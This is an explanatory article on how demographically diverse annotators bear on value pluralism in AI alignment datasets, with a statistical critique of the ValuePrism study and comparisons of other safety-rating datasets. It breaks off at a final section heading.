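# How well demographically diverse annotators represent plural values in alignment datasets

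## Value datasets, annotators and the meanings of pluralism

A value dataset is a collection of recorded values, norms, preferences or judgements of harm that developers use to train or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People ask these models moral and personal questions but disagree about the right answers. Makers of value datasets therefore often recruit annotators, people whom they pay or invite to judge the contents, from many demographic groups, and report that the groups accept what they see. What that acceptance shows about a dataset's pluralism depends on what the annotators judged, how the makers compared the groups, and what it means for a dataset to hold plural values.

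### How developers make a value dataset

An item is whatever an annotator judges in one step, such as a claim about a value in some situation or a chatbot's answer to a user. People write some items and language models generate others. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines both sources in its dataset, ValuePrism. The situations came from queries that people had typed into an online demonstration of another system, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 supplied values, rights and duties that bear on each one. One situation is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Honesty counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being counts in favor of it. Each of those two statements can serve as an item.

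Annotators then judge the items. An annotator who reads "honesty opposes telling this lie" might mark whether honesty is relevant to the situation, whether it counts against the lie, or whether she agrees with the statement as a whole. In a preference dataset, which developers use to tune chatbots, she would instead read two answers to a user who asks whether to tell the lie, and pick the better one.

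Next the makers decide whether and how to combine the judgements. If four out of five annotators agree that honesty opposes the lie, the dataset can hold all five answers, an average, or the single label "opposes" after a majority vote. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the makers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, first released only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores.

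Developers use the finished data to train or test models. In training, they adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. Sorensen and colleagues trained their own model, Kaleido, to produce values for new situations and to predict whether each supports or opposes the action. In testing, developers compare a model's answers with the labels and count the matches. Either way, values missing from the list have no effect. If nobody had entered the friend's well-being, Kaleido would have had no example of it to learn from in this situation, and a model would lose no marks in testing for leaving it out.

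Developers began to look for more varied annotators partly because of who was in the early pools. Training on human feedback fits a model to the preferences of the people who gave it, so a pool that over-represents some demographic groups can bias the result (*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026). Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, add that common selection practices under-sample the perspectives most relevant to the task. Researchers also grew uneasy about treating disagreement as noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes Dawid and Skene's influential 1979 method, which assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates each annotator's error rate. Under that assumption, the fifth annotator in the example above made a mistake. Yet in an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite, annotators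 disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Some dataset developers responded by recruiting widely, as Aroyo and colleagues did in 2023 for the safety ratings in their dataset DICES. Outsiders can't easily track this practice, because after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were.

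### Value pluralism, political pluralism, relativism and demographic diversity

Value pluralism is the thesis that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one another or to a single "supervalue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts it with monism, the view that only one value is ultimate. The two views differ, for example, on whether to lie to spare a friend's feelings. A monist who thinks that only pleasure matters will treat honesty and the friend's feelings as two sources of pleasure and ask which choice yields more of it. A pluralist will count the two separately, and can then explain why someone who rightly tells the lie may still regret the dishonesty. That regret is hard to make sense of if the person merely chose more of one good over less of it. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher often associated with pluralism,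 went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he denied that values share a common measure and that any general rule ranks them in advance.

Recording plural values doesn't require more than one annotator. One person can feel torn between honesty and friendship, and a dataset with one careful author could record both. Such a record would not prove pluralism true, because many monists accept that people face several values when they choose, but hold that all of these serve one deeper value. Sorensen and colleagues take no hard stance on whether pluralism is true, and no number of annotators could settle the question. Annotators can, however, help check whether a dataset includes the considerations that people actually weigh.

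Political pluralism concerns the limits a government may place on people who act on their own values. In the version that Sorensen and colleagues describe, it is the view that diversity benefits a democratic society and that diverse groups should share power. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) also lists it separately from moral and value pluralism. A person can defend toleration without believing that values are plural. For example, someone may be certain that only honesty matters and still object to a law that forced her view on friends who tell kind lies.

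The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes descriptive from metaethical relativism. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree about morality deeply and widely, and far more than they agree. Metaethical relativism holds that the truth or justification of a moral judgement is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group, so "it is wrong to lie to spare a friend" could be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Value pluralists need not accept either. According to Weinstock's *Moral pluralism* (1998), pluralists differ from relativists in holding that there are rational constraints on what can count as a moral value.

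Whether a pluralist accepts relativism affects how they read an annotation study. If moral truth is relative to a group's convictions, a group's settled acceptance of an item nearly makes that item correct for the group. A pluralist who rejects relativism treats acceptance only as evidence, because the group could be wrong. It might reject a genuine value or approve a spurious one, such as the amusement of deceiving a friend.

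Demographic diversity is how a set of people is spread over categories such as race, gender, age, religion and sexual orientation. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) points out that how diverse a group looks depends on which attribute one picks, and that there are several concepts of diversity even for a single attribute. One of the paper's examples also applies to annotators. In a population, 40% of people belong to group A and 20% each to groups B, C and D. One pool of ten annotators has six members from A, two from B, two from C and none from D. A second pool has none from A, two from B, two from C and six from D.

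- On an egalitarian concept, which looks for even numbers across the groups, the two pools tie.
- A representative concept compares each pool with the population. By simple subtraction the first pool comes closer, since it is off by 20 percentage points in two groups and the second pool is off by 40 in two (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga themselves suggest that the second might count as more diverse in this sense).
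- A normic concept takes account of social power. If A has long been dominant and D has long suffered exclusion, it favours the second pool.

A developer who reports "diverse annotators" without saying which concept applies has left the claim open.

One group of annotators can be more demographically diverse than another and still hold a narrower range of values. Imagine six hospice nurses who differ in race, age, religion and sexual orientation. Years of the same work have persuaded all six that a kind lie to a friend is right and that honesty hardly matters in the decision. Now imagine three brothers in their thirties who share a race and a faith and have similar incomes. The eldest thinks that lying is always forbidden. The second puts friendship first. The third objects to the lie because it takes from the friend the chance to decide for himself what to do about the truth. The brothers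 would give the dataset more values, although the nurses would look much more diverse in a table of annotator demographics.

Demographic categories carry some information about people's values, but which category matters depends on the value. *DVMap* (2026) analyzed the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, and found wide variation within a single country. On nearly half of the questions, answers from the United States had an entropy above 1.0 (entropy is zero when everyone answers alike and rises as answers become more varied). Religion, income or occupation predicted some kinds of value better than country did. Values predict demographics only weakly. In an experiment in *ExpertIVS* (2026), a language model inferred people's demographic attributes from accounts of their values, with average accuracy ranging from 39.5% for Kenya to 59.2% for the United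 Kingdom. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), clusters of annotators based on descriptions of their values predicted ratings better than the best demographic groupings did.

Fazelpour and Fleisher offer a reason to expect such a gap, at least for marginalised groups. They draw on feminist standpoint theory, which distinguishes belonging to a group from having a standpoint. A standpoint is a set of concepts, abilities and habits of attention that people achieve together by reflecting critically on the oppression a group faces and resisting it. Members of the group are more likely to achieve it, but membership alone does not confer it, and outsiders can achieve it too. A developer who recruits by category and assumes that the recruits have the standpoint risks what Fazelpour and Fleisher call "a false confidence about inclusion". They recommend partnering with community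 leaders, experts and advocacy groups to raise the chance of reaching people with the relevant knowledge. They also caution that social diversity may make disagreement more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Three claims that a check by diverse annotators might support

When annotators from many groups approve of a dataset, a reader could conclude that each group accepts its contents, that no group's values are missing from it, or that each group had a say in it. A value pluralist has most reason to ask what is missing, because annotators can approve of a dataset that leaves out a basic value. A political pluralist will want to know who had a say.

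Acceptance is the easiest of these to study. The makers compute the share of items that each group's members accept and compare these agreement rates. Suppose the only item about the lie is "honesty opposes it". Almost everyone can accept that, including people who would readily tell the lie because they think kindness counts for more than honesty. Every group would score near 100%, and the data would omit the friend's well-being. The choice of situations can have a similar effect. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), DICES and PRISM, two datasets with demographically varied annotators, do not systematically target cases likely to divide people. High agreement on easy cases is weak evidence of agreement on hard ones.

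Acceptance across groups still gives an item some support. Fazelpour and Fleisher observe that when people reach the same conclusion by different reasoning or from different evidence, their agreement can confirm it more strongly than agreement among people who reason alike. The added strength comes from the variety of reasoning, so six nurses who accept an item for the same reason support it little more than one would. Annotation tasks seldom ask for reasons, so the labels usually don't show whether annotators reasoned differently.

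Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the values and views that people hold on its items. Sorensen and colleagues asked annotators whether they agreed with each listed value, right or duty, and separately whether any perspective was missing. The missing-perspective rate, the share of situations for which annotators report such a gap, bears on coverage in a way that an agreement rate does not. However, it can miss gaps because it depends on what comes to mind. An annotator may read "honesty" and "friend's well-being", accept both, and never think of the friend's right to the truth until somebody mentions it.

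Increasing a dataset's coverage can also lower its acceptance. If the list included a duty never to deceive a member of one's own faith, which some annotators hold and others reject, the dataset would cover more of what people value, but its agreement rate would fall if annotators were asked whether they personally agree. A dataset limited to uncontroversial values would score higher on acceptance because it left out the contested ones.

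Whether people have a say depends on the procedure. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* treats alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on the right values) as a governance problem that requires legitimate input from the populations the systems affect. One of its examples is Collective Constitutional AI, which drew a model's governing principles from public deliberation. Participants in such a process help decide what is included, whereas annotators who judge finished items do so only if their judgements can remove, change or add items. If a language model wrote "honesty opposes the lie" and a hundred members of a minority faith agreed with it, they would have accepted the item without helping to choose it.

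The reverse can also happen. Members of a group may have a say, arguing for the friend's right to the truth, but lose a majority vote and end up with a list that they reject and that omits the value they argued for. Fazelpour and Fleisher hold that including dissent is part of a fair procedure and that the integrity of the process has value in its own right, whatever its effect on the finished system. To find out whether a group had a say, one has to look at who chose the items and what happened to the objections, because an agreement rate measures only people's response to the finished items.

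## The ValuePrism study and its finding of no group differences

The 2023 ValuePrism study included an early and fairly direct test of whose values a dataset contains. GPT-4 wrote the dataset's values, rights and duties. Because the model might favor the majority's outlook, the researchers asked several hundred people of varied backgrounds to judge a sample. The groups' answers did not differ significantly after correction for the number of tests. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, so these results are a poor guide to what a current model would write, and anyone who generates values with a newer model still has to ask whose values it produces.

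### What ValuePrism contains

ValuePrism's situations come from 1.3 million entries that visitors typed into the demo of Delphi, an AI system that judges the morality of everyday actions. Sorensen and colleagues used a smaller language model to discard entries that weren't actions or were unrelated to morality, and filtered out questions by keyword. Much of the material was toxic or sexually explicit, so they took 95% of their situations from the milder entries and 5% from the full range. The final 31,000 situations include opening the refrigerator without apologising, allowing cats to kill mice and rising against an evil government. The largest cluster contains 732 variations on stealing bread to relieve hunger.

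GPT-4 was instructed to list any values, rights and duties that people might think relevant to a situation, including conflicting ones. In this scheme, a value is a good or ideal that people pursue, a right is a claim that someone has against others or society, and a duty is what a person owes to others. For each entry, GPT-4 wrote one to three sentences linking it to the situation and labeled whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. When the action was declaring one's full income to the tax agency, for example, honesty and the duty to obey the law supported it, a right to privacy opposed it, and financial security could do either. The model produced 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties, about seven entries per situation, for $1,043.80. Many entries recur, and only 4,200 of the values are distinct.

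Sorensen and colleagues used GPT-4 for practical reasons. In their informal comparison, they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4, but GPT-4's were often broader. Paying people to write lists for 31,000 situations would also have cost too much. But because GPT-4 draws on its training text, they feared that its output "may be limited to the values of certain majority groups". Earlier research had reported biases in language models against marginalised groups.

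One of the ValuePrism researchers' checks on coverage did not use annotators. They took 41 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, used a text-comparison model to find the 20 closest ValuePrism entries for each, and read those entries themselves. They found a match for every right except protection from arbitrary interference with a person's privacy, home and reputation. ValuePrism does contain "right to privacy", so the search can miss relevant entries. A high score on this check is also weak evidence that the dataset covers minority values, because the declaration lists widely endorsed rights and would not include a value that only a small religious community holds.

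### Recruitment and the two questions

To find out whose values GPT-4's output represented, Sorensen and colleagues recruited annotators through CloudResearch, an online service that can target participants by demographic. They sought out marginalised groups as far as the service allowed. All the annotators were based in the United States, which the researchers name as a limitation because values vary between countries.

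The annotators made about 31,000 judgements of 683 items, which belonged to 100 situations and made up about 0.3% of the dataset. The paper reports 613 annotators in its main text and 612 in its appendix. Each person made roughly 50 judgements, and each item received about 45. Sorensen and colleagues also recorded the annotators' age, gender, race, political orientation, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity (how much religion matters in a person's life) and education.

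The survey showed annotators an action, such as copying a brushless drivetrain (a type of electric motor assembly) without credit, followed by the items for that action. The first item in this example was the claim that such copying undermines the value of creativity because it does not appreciate the original work. Annotators answered yes or no to whether they personally agreed, and were instructed to go by their own subjective values. Another screen then listed all the items for the action, and annotators could type in any opinion or perspective that was missing.

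A "no" to the first question is hard to interpret. The annotator may reject creativity as a value, think it irrelevant to drivetrains, or accept it as a relevant value but find the explanation poor. A "yes" can also be easy to give, because GPT-4 often hedged. In the tax example, it wrote a privacy item that begins "You may feel that" and continues with the idea that disclosing income could infringe a right to privacy. Someone who cares little about financial privacy can still agree that other people may feel that way.

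The second question lets annotators add views that the items leave out. All six items about the drivetrain count against copying it without credit. A hobbyist who believes that designs should circulate freely might agree with all of them, and her answers would show that belief only if she typed it into the box.

Sorensen and colleagues sorted the typed answers by whether they reported a missing perspective. Blank boxes and replies such as "Nothing I can think of" counted as reporting none. Many of the remaining answers didn't name one either. Some annotators typed only "Yes", and others wrote remarks such as "do what is correct", which are hard to turn into a value, right or duty. Sorensen and colleagues treat this difficulty as a weakness of their framework, since some perspectives don't fit its three types. Because many answers were so vague, the missing-perspective rate measures how often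 people felt that something was absent, not how many values GPT-4 missed.

### Agreement and missing perspectives by group

Annotators agreed with 81% of the items on average and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The table shows the rates Sorensen and colleagues report by race, sexual orientation and politics, for groups of at least ten annotators.

| Category | Group | Annotators | Agreement rate | Missing-perspective rate |
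|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White | 168 | 80.5% | 30.8% |
| | Black | 115 | 81.7% | 32.1% |
| | Asian | 61 | 82.6% | 31.3% |
| | Hispanic or Latinx | 34 | 76.8% | 35.8% |
| | Multiracial | 17 | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Sexual orientation | Straight | 390 | 81.6% | 29.1% |
| | Bisexual | 35 | 82.8% | 56.5% |
| | Pansexual | 15 | 85.2% | 26.6% |
| | Lesbian | 10 | 80.2% | 15.9% |
| Politics | Liberal | 102 | 82.6% | 30.2% |
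| | Lean liberal | 139 | 81.9% | 34.5% |
| | Moderate | 89 | 82.3% | 31.1% |
| | Lean conservative | 93 | 79.8% | 28.3% |
| | Conservative | 45 | 80.0% | 26.3% |

Agreement varies little between groups. Rates for the five political groups lie within three percentage points of one another, as do rates for white, Black and Asian annotators. Hispanic annotators agreed least often of the groups in the table, at 76.8%, but there were only 34 of them. That rate has a reported standard error of 7.4 points, an estimate of how far it would typically move with a different sample of people. The 3.7-point gap between Hispanic and white annotators could therefore easily be due to chance.

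However, the printed standard errors for agreement are probably too large. They closely match the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1), where *p* is the group's rate and *n* its number of annotators. That formula suits a survey in which each person gives one yes-or-no answer. Here each person gave about 50, and averages over 50 answers usually differ less from person to person than single answers do.

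Missing-perspective rates vary more, from 15.9% to 56.5% in the table. Each annotator saw far fewer situations than items, so these rates are based on fewer answers, and several of the groups are small.

### Thirty-two tests and two low p-values

Sorensen and colleagues ran 32 tests to see whether gaps like these could be due to chance. Twenty-four were difference tests, whose null hypothesis is that groups do not differ. The other eight were regressions, whose null hypothesis is that answers are not correlated with an ordered characteristic such as age. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

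Sixteen of the tests were analyses of variance, which compare the averages of all the subgroups in a category at once. There was one test for each of the eight demographic categories on each of the two questions. None of the results was statistically significant. The p-values ranged from .132, for education and missing perspectives, to .995, for religiosity and agreement.

The other sixteen tests were simpler but covered the same categories and questions. Age, religiosity, education and political orientation have a natural order, so Sorensen and colleagues used regressions to test whether answers changed steadily along it, for example from liberal to conservative. For race, gender, sexual orientation and religion, which have no such order, they used t-tests to compare the average answer of the most common subgroup with that of everyone else. Fourteen of the sixteen p-values were above .10,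 and the other two were below .05. Men were more likely than everyone else to report a missing perspective (p = .021), and straight annotators were less likely than everyone else to report one (p = .029).

Only the result for sexual orientation fits the worry about majority bias. If GPT-4 had mostly written down the majority's values, people outside the majority should have noticed more missing perspectives, as annotators who were not straight did. The result for gender, if anything, suggests the opposite. Men reported a missing perspective 33.8% of the time and women 28.0%, although men are not the group one would expect a language model to neglect.

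Even if no groups differed, each test would have a 5% chance of a p-value below .05, so 32 tests would produce 1.6 such results on average. Sorensen and colleagues got two, .021 and .029. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold to .05/32, or about .0016. Both p-values were well above it, so no result was significant after the correction.

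Comparing the most common subgroup with everyone else can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. Black and Asian annotators agreed slightly more often than white annotators, and Hispanic annotators agreed less often. Sorensen and colleagues pooled all non-white annotators, so these gaps partly cancelled out, and comparing the pooled group's agreement with that of white annotators gave a p-value of .486.

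### Uncounted annotators and the bisexual group

The main text reports 613 annotators, but the tables in the appendix cover fewer. The groups under gender, age and politics each add up to 468, which leaves out 145 people. The groups under race add up to 412, which leaves out 201. The paper does not explain either shortfall. Perhaps some annotators skipped the demographic questions or did not finish the survey. If the people who dropped out differed from the rest, for instance because they found the items alien and gave up, the published rates would make the groups look more alike than they were.

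The study included very few annotators from several of the groups it was meant to reach. Its tables list eight Native American annotators, five non-binary, five gay and two Middle Eastern. Two people are too few to show whether ValuePrism leaves out what Middle Eastern Americans value. Recruitment by race worked better than these small numbers suggest, since about 41% of the annotators in the table for race were White and 28% were Black. The pool was less varied in education, with about 61% of annotators holding at least a bachelor's degree.

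The largest gap between sizeable groups is by sexual orientation. The 35 bisexual annotators reported a missing perspective 56.5% of the time, almost twice the 29.1% rate among straight annotators. But they agreed with the items slightly more often than straight annotators did, so agreement rates alone would not reveal this gap. Bisexual annotators may have found the items acceptable but thought they left out things that mattered, or they may have been more willing, for some other reason, to type something into the box.

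Neither of the two tests that cover this gap isolates it. The t-test for sexual orientation compared straight annotators with all the others together. The others had a missing-perspective rate of about 40%, weighted by subgroup size. Without the bisexual annotators it would have been about 27%, slightly below the rate for straight annotators. The low p-value therefore seems to come from the bisexual annotators, so the label "not straight" is misleading. The analysis of variance kept the subgroups separate but compared all nine at once, including five with six members or fewer, and gave a p-value of .141.

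The gap between bisexual and straight annotators is 27.4 percentage points, about three times its standard error if one combines the errors that Sorensen and colleagues print for the two groups. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if they had planned the comparison from the start. But they had not, and the appendix lists about 60 subgroups on each question, so a gap picked out as the most striking is weaker evidence of a real difference. The paper prints the figure without discussing it. The sensible next step would have been to survey a few hundred bisexual annotators and ask them to spell out what was missing.

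### What Sorensen and colleagues concluded

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that they "do not reject the null hypothesis that there is no difference between groups". This doesn't establish that the groups are equal, because a study with too few people can miss a real difference. They hope for "more extensive, larger-scale surveying in future work" and want to extend the study to other countries. In the datasheet, a standard form that documents how a dataset was made, they report no significant takeaways about which groups ValuePrism represents best, and they say they don't believe the dataset is necessarily a comprehensive set of representative human values.

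The paper's appendix goes further, citing the agreement rate of over 80% as a sign that most of ValuePrism consists of "agreed upon human values", at least in the majority of cases. An average can't show that any particular item is agreed upon, and the appendix also lists items on which liberals and conservatives disagreed sharply.

The paper's ethics statement is more misleading, because someone who read only that statement would think a demographically diverse panel had found almost nothing missing. It describes recruiting annotators from various backgrounds as a response to the danger of majority bias, then reports that less than 1% of the situations were found lacking. But those annotators reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The lower figure fits a separate quality check, in which workers suggested missing values 0.35% of the time.

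Researchers still use ValuePrism, and *Labels have Human Values* (2026) includes it among its datasets. The download contains GPT-4's output attached to the situations. The 31,000 survey judgements are not part of the dataset as its datasheet describes it, so a researcher who wanted to follow up on the bisexual annotators would need the original survey answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, which has the same first author as ValuePrism, notes that the dataset has no demographics. It still lists 4,500 raters and 199,000 ratings for ValuePrism, because it treats each value, right or duty as an annotator. For example, the ratings from "Honesty" are GPT-4's labels for whether honesty supports or opposes each action. A reader who took these raters for 4,500 people would badly overestimate how much human judgement the dataset contains.

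## Who is recruited and what they are asked

Sorensen and colleagues asked one pool of annotators two questions about ValuePrism. Different annotators or different questions might have produced different answers, and no statistical test can make up for these choices afterwards. For example, a test can't show what Muslims find missing if hardly any Muslims take part, and groups will look alike even when their views differ if nearly everyone says yes to a question.

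### Building a diverse pool

Researchers often find annotators through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people sign up for short paid tasks. A common way to make a pool diverse is to set quotas, usually in proportion to each group's share of the population. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) used quotas for age, ethnicity, gender and political party when they collected posts from Americans' feeds on X. They recruited 281 people on Prolific but could not fill 17 of the 109 places for people aged 55 and over, so they picked 17 of their older participants at random and sampled posts from them a second time. This raised older people's share of the posts but added no posts from older people who don't use Prolific or who would refuse to install the browser extension that downloaded each participant's feed.

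A proportional quota also yields few people from small groups. In a sample of 281, a group that makes up 1% of the population gets about three places. Researchers who want to compare groups therefore recruit more people from small groups than their share of the population. Sorensen and colleagues did this by targeting marginalised groups on CloudResearch. For D3, which records how offensive people find pieces of text, and DICES-990, the version of DICES with 990 items, researchers instead gave each item to a balanced set of raters from different countries.

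The overall average of a balanced pool doesn't describe any real population. If half the raters are American and half are Indian, the average doesn't represent the two countries combined, because India has about four times as many people. Such a dataset is good for comparing Americans with Indians, but anyone who wants an overall figure has to weight the answers by population first.

### Five pools compared

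In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets in which people rate content for safety or harm. Their search returned 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. The table shows five of the eight, including DIVE, which contains ratings of AI-generated images, and NLPositionality, whose raters judged hate speech.

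| Dataset | Raters | Items | Average raters per item | Raters' countries | Main demographics recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 119 | 990 | 52 | Residents of the United States and India | Age, gender, ethnicity, education |
| PRISM | About 1,300 | About 7,500 | 1 | Residents of ten or more countries | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment |
| DIVE | 636 | About 1,000 | 32 | Residents of the United Kingdom and United States, born in ten or more countries | Age, gender, ethnicity |
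| NLPositionality | 505 | 299 | 18 | Ten or more countries, but 97% of raters in one cultural zone | Age, gender, ethnicity |
| D3 | About 4,300 | About 4,600 | 30 | Residents of ten or more countries | Age, gender, socio-economic status |

A large number of ratings can come from few people. DICES-990 has about 51,300 ratings from 119 raters, or about 430 each. D3 has about 153,300 ratings, or roughly 36 per rater. DICES-990 has a third as many ratings as D3 but less than 3% as many raters. If ten DICES-990 raters share an unusual view, that view will appear in thousands of ratings.

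PRISM has many more raters than DICES-990, but each one judged only their own conversations with a chatbot. If raters in one country report more unsafe answers than raters in another, the first group may be stricter or may have received worse answers. DICES-990 avoids this problem because dozens of people judged each conversation.

A count of countries can mislead too. NLPositionality's raters come from at least ten countries, but 97% are from one cultural zone, a set of countries with similar values and histories. (The zones don't follow geography closely, and the Latin American zone includes the Philippines.) Only about 15 of the 505 raters come from the other zones. The true number of raters may be lower than 505, because the dataset identifies sessions rather than people, and the same person could have taken part more than once. D3 covers many countries and has the most raters in the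 table, but it doesn't record ethnicity, so researchers can't use it to check whether Black and white Brazilians give different ratings.

Across the eight datasets, Saakyan and colleagues found that two kinds of culture were underrepresented. One combines traditional values with an emphasis on self-expression. The other combines a secular outlook with an emphasis on economic and physical security.

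### Why recruits may be unlike the rest of their group

A quota for Black annotators selects from the Black people who use the platform, notice the task and meet its other requirements. Each of these filters can exclude people whose views differ from those of the people who remain.

Language can also limit who takes part. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in five countries for a survey of what people want from chatbots. Each sample matched its country's population by age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched by race. But participants in India read the material in Hindi or English, so someone who reads only Tamil could not have taken part, even if she fit the demographic quotas.

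Platforms also let researchers filter workers by their record. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people on Prolific who had passed filters for English fluency and approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that other researchers accepted. They excluded two more workers, who had answered in Spanish despite the language filter, because they could not interpret the answers reliably. An approval-rate filter keeps out careless workers, but it may also keep out people whose honest answers looked wrong to whoever checked them. Arzberger and colleagues mention a harsher practice, filtering out workers with "strong opinions". On moral questions, that could remove the people who would object to a dataset's contents.

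The people who remain can be unusual in ways a quota doesn't control. ValuePrism's annotators were notably secular as well as highly educated. Of the 468 in its table for religion, 37% called themselves atheist or agnostic, three were Hindu and two were Muslim. Sorensen and colleagues tabulate each category separately, so a reader can't tell whether the 115 Black annotators were as secular as the whole pool. If they were, their answers would be a poor guide to what religious Black Americans find missing.

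Targeted recruitment can also only reach people who have told the platform about the relevant trait. A gay man who hides his orientation from his family may not want a company to store it either. The gay annotators a platform can find are therefore likely to be those who are more open about their orientation, and few of them may share his worries about privacy or family duty. For each of ValuePrism's demographic questions, at most nine of the tabulated annotators chose "prefer not to say". Perhaps few people mind such questions, or those who do had already stayed away or dropped out.

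Saakyan and colleagues point out that people with several nationalities may report whichever earns the highest wages on a platform, so they treat country of birth as a better guide to culture than nationality. They also prefer it to country of residence, because a recent immigrant may not have absorbed the local culture. But country of birth is an imperfect guide too, because people who emigrate can differ from those who stay. DIVE's raters live in Britain or the United States, and one born in Nigeria may not think like people who live in Lagos.

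Researchers lose more people during the study itself. When Epstein and colleagues recruited a second group of Americans to rate the posts, 1,276 people began the survey and 1,079 completed all their ratings. The task took about an hour and included attention checks and a test in which participants had to match the researchers' reading of at least two of four posts. One of the values in the test was "face", which concerns a person's public image. The test checks that raters understand the terms, but it may also exclude people who were raised with a different idea of what protecting one's image involves.

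Researchers could measure how much these effects matter by giving the same items to Black annotators on a platform and to a random sample of Black adults, then comparing the answers. Sorensen and colleagues had no such random sample, so their results show only what members of each group on CloudResearch thought. Generalizing to the whole group requires assuming that these members represent it.

### Why combinations of categories empty quickly

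People belong to several categories at once, so a dataset could suit Hispanic annotators and bisexual annotators on average but not people who are both. Checking this takes far more people than checking either category alone. Of ValuePrism's 468 annotators, about 7.5% are bisexual and 8.3% are Hispanic. If the two characteristics are unrelated, about 0.6% are both, or three people. Only about a tenth of the annotators are conservative, so if that is unrelated too, the expected number of bisexual Hispanic conservatives is 0.3. To expect even 30 bisexual Hispanic annotators, ValuePrism would have needed nearly 5,000 people recruited in the same way.

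Even when raters are spread evenly across demographic groups, each combination of groups may contain very few people. Two countries, two genders, three age bands and four levels of education make 48 combinations. With 119 raters, as in DICES-990, an even spread would put two or three people in each. None of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined had quotas for combinations of cultural background with age, gender and ethnicity.

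Arzberger and colleagues tried to widen the mix of gender, ethnicity and ability among their workers by recruiting in several rounds and adjusting the filters each time. Three of their 30 workers were non-binary, a much higher share than in most similar pools. However, 17 were white, ten were Black, and only one each identified as Asian, mixed or other, so any result for Asian workers would reflect one person's opinion.

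### Four ways to ask about an item

In one ValuePrism situation, Somali pirates ransom a ship to feed their families. GPT-4 listed justice as a value at stake, because the pirates are trying to correct economic inequality and see their cause as just. If an annotator were a retired ship's captain who hates piracy, his answer would depend on which of four questions he was asked.

- **Could someone reasonably hold this?** The captain may say yes, since he can see why a hungry pirate would think so.
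- **Do you agree?** He says no. When Sorensen and colleagues asked their diverse pool this question, only 24% agreed with the claim.
- **Is anything missing?** He might add the crew's right to safety if the list leaves it out, whatever he thinks of the claim about justice.
- **What would another group say?** Now he has to guess what Somali fishermen think, and his answer shows how he pictures them.

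The same annotators, holding the same views, could produce a high "approval" rate when asked whether a response is reasonable and a low one when asked whether they agree with it.

### ValuePrism's quality check

Sorensen and colleagues used the reasonableness question in a separate check on MTurk. Three workers judged whether each of GPT-4's entries for about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset, was "good", meaning relevant, sensible and reasonable. The researchers asked workers to consider whether someone else could find an explanation reasonable even if they themselves disagreed with it, and reassured them that they might see no bad examples by chance. Workers could also tick a box and write a few words if they thought a value, right or duty was missing.

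All three workers agreed that 91% of the items were good, and workers offered additions 0.35% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because single ratings were "good" 97% of the time. If each worker had approved a random 97% of the items without reading them, all three would still have approved about 91% (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). If the workers had all objected to the same few items, the share with three approvals would have been close to 97%. Their objections must therefore have been scattered almost at random. This could mean that hardly any items were bad and the objections were slips or matters of taste, or that some workers paid little attention.

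Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, makes the same point. It compares *P*, the observed share of pairs of ratings that match, with *P*ₑ, the share expected by chance given how common each answer is:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When 97% of ratings are "good", two ratings match by chance 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Sorensen and colleagues report a kappa of .04, which corresponds to a match rate of about 94.4%, or 0.2 percentage points above chance.

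Sorensen and colleagues explain that kappa is often low when answers are highly skewed, and they point to the high absolute agreement instead. They are right that a low kappa doesn't prove carelessness here, because with so few "bad" ratings, a few stray clicks can pull kappa close to zero. But high absolute agreement doesn't show that workers could tell good items from bad ones, since workers who approved nearly everything without reading would agree just as often.

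Percent agreement and kappa also diverged widely in another task in the same paper. Pairs of workers agreed 90.3% of the time on whether values were relevant to a situation, with a kappa of .073. They agreed less often, 86.0% of the time, on whether a label such as "supports" or "opposes" was correct, yet kappa was much higher at .345. Workers objected to the same labels much more often than chance would predict.

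### Why a reasonableness question hides group differences

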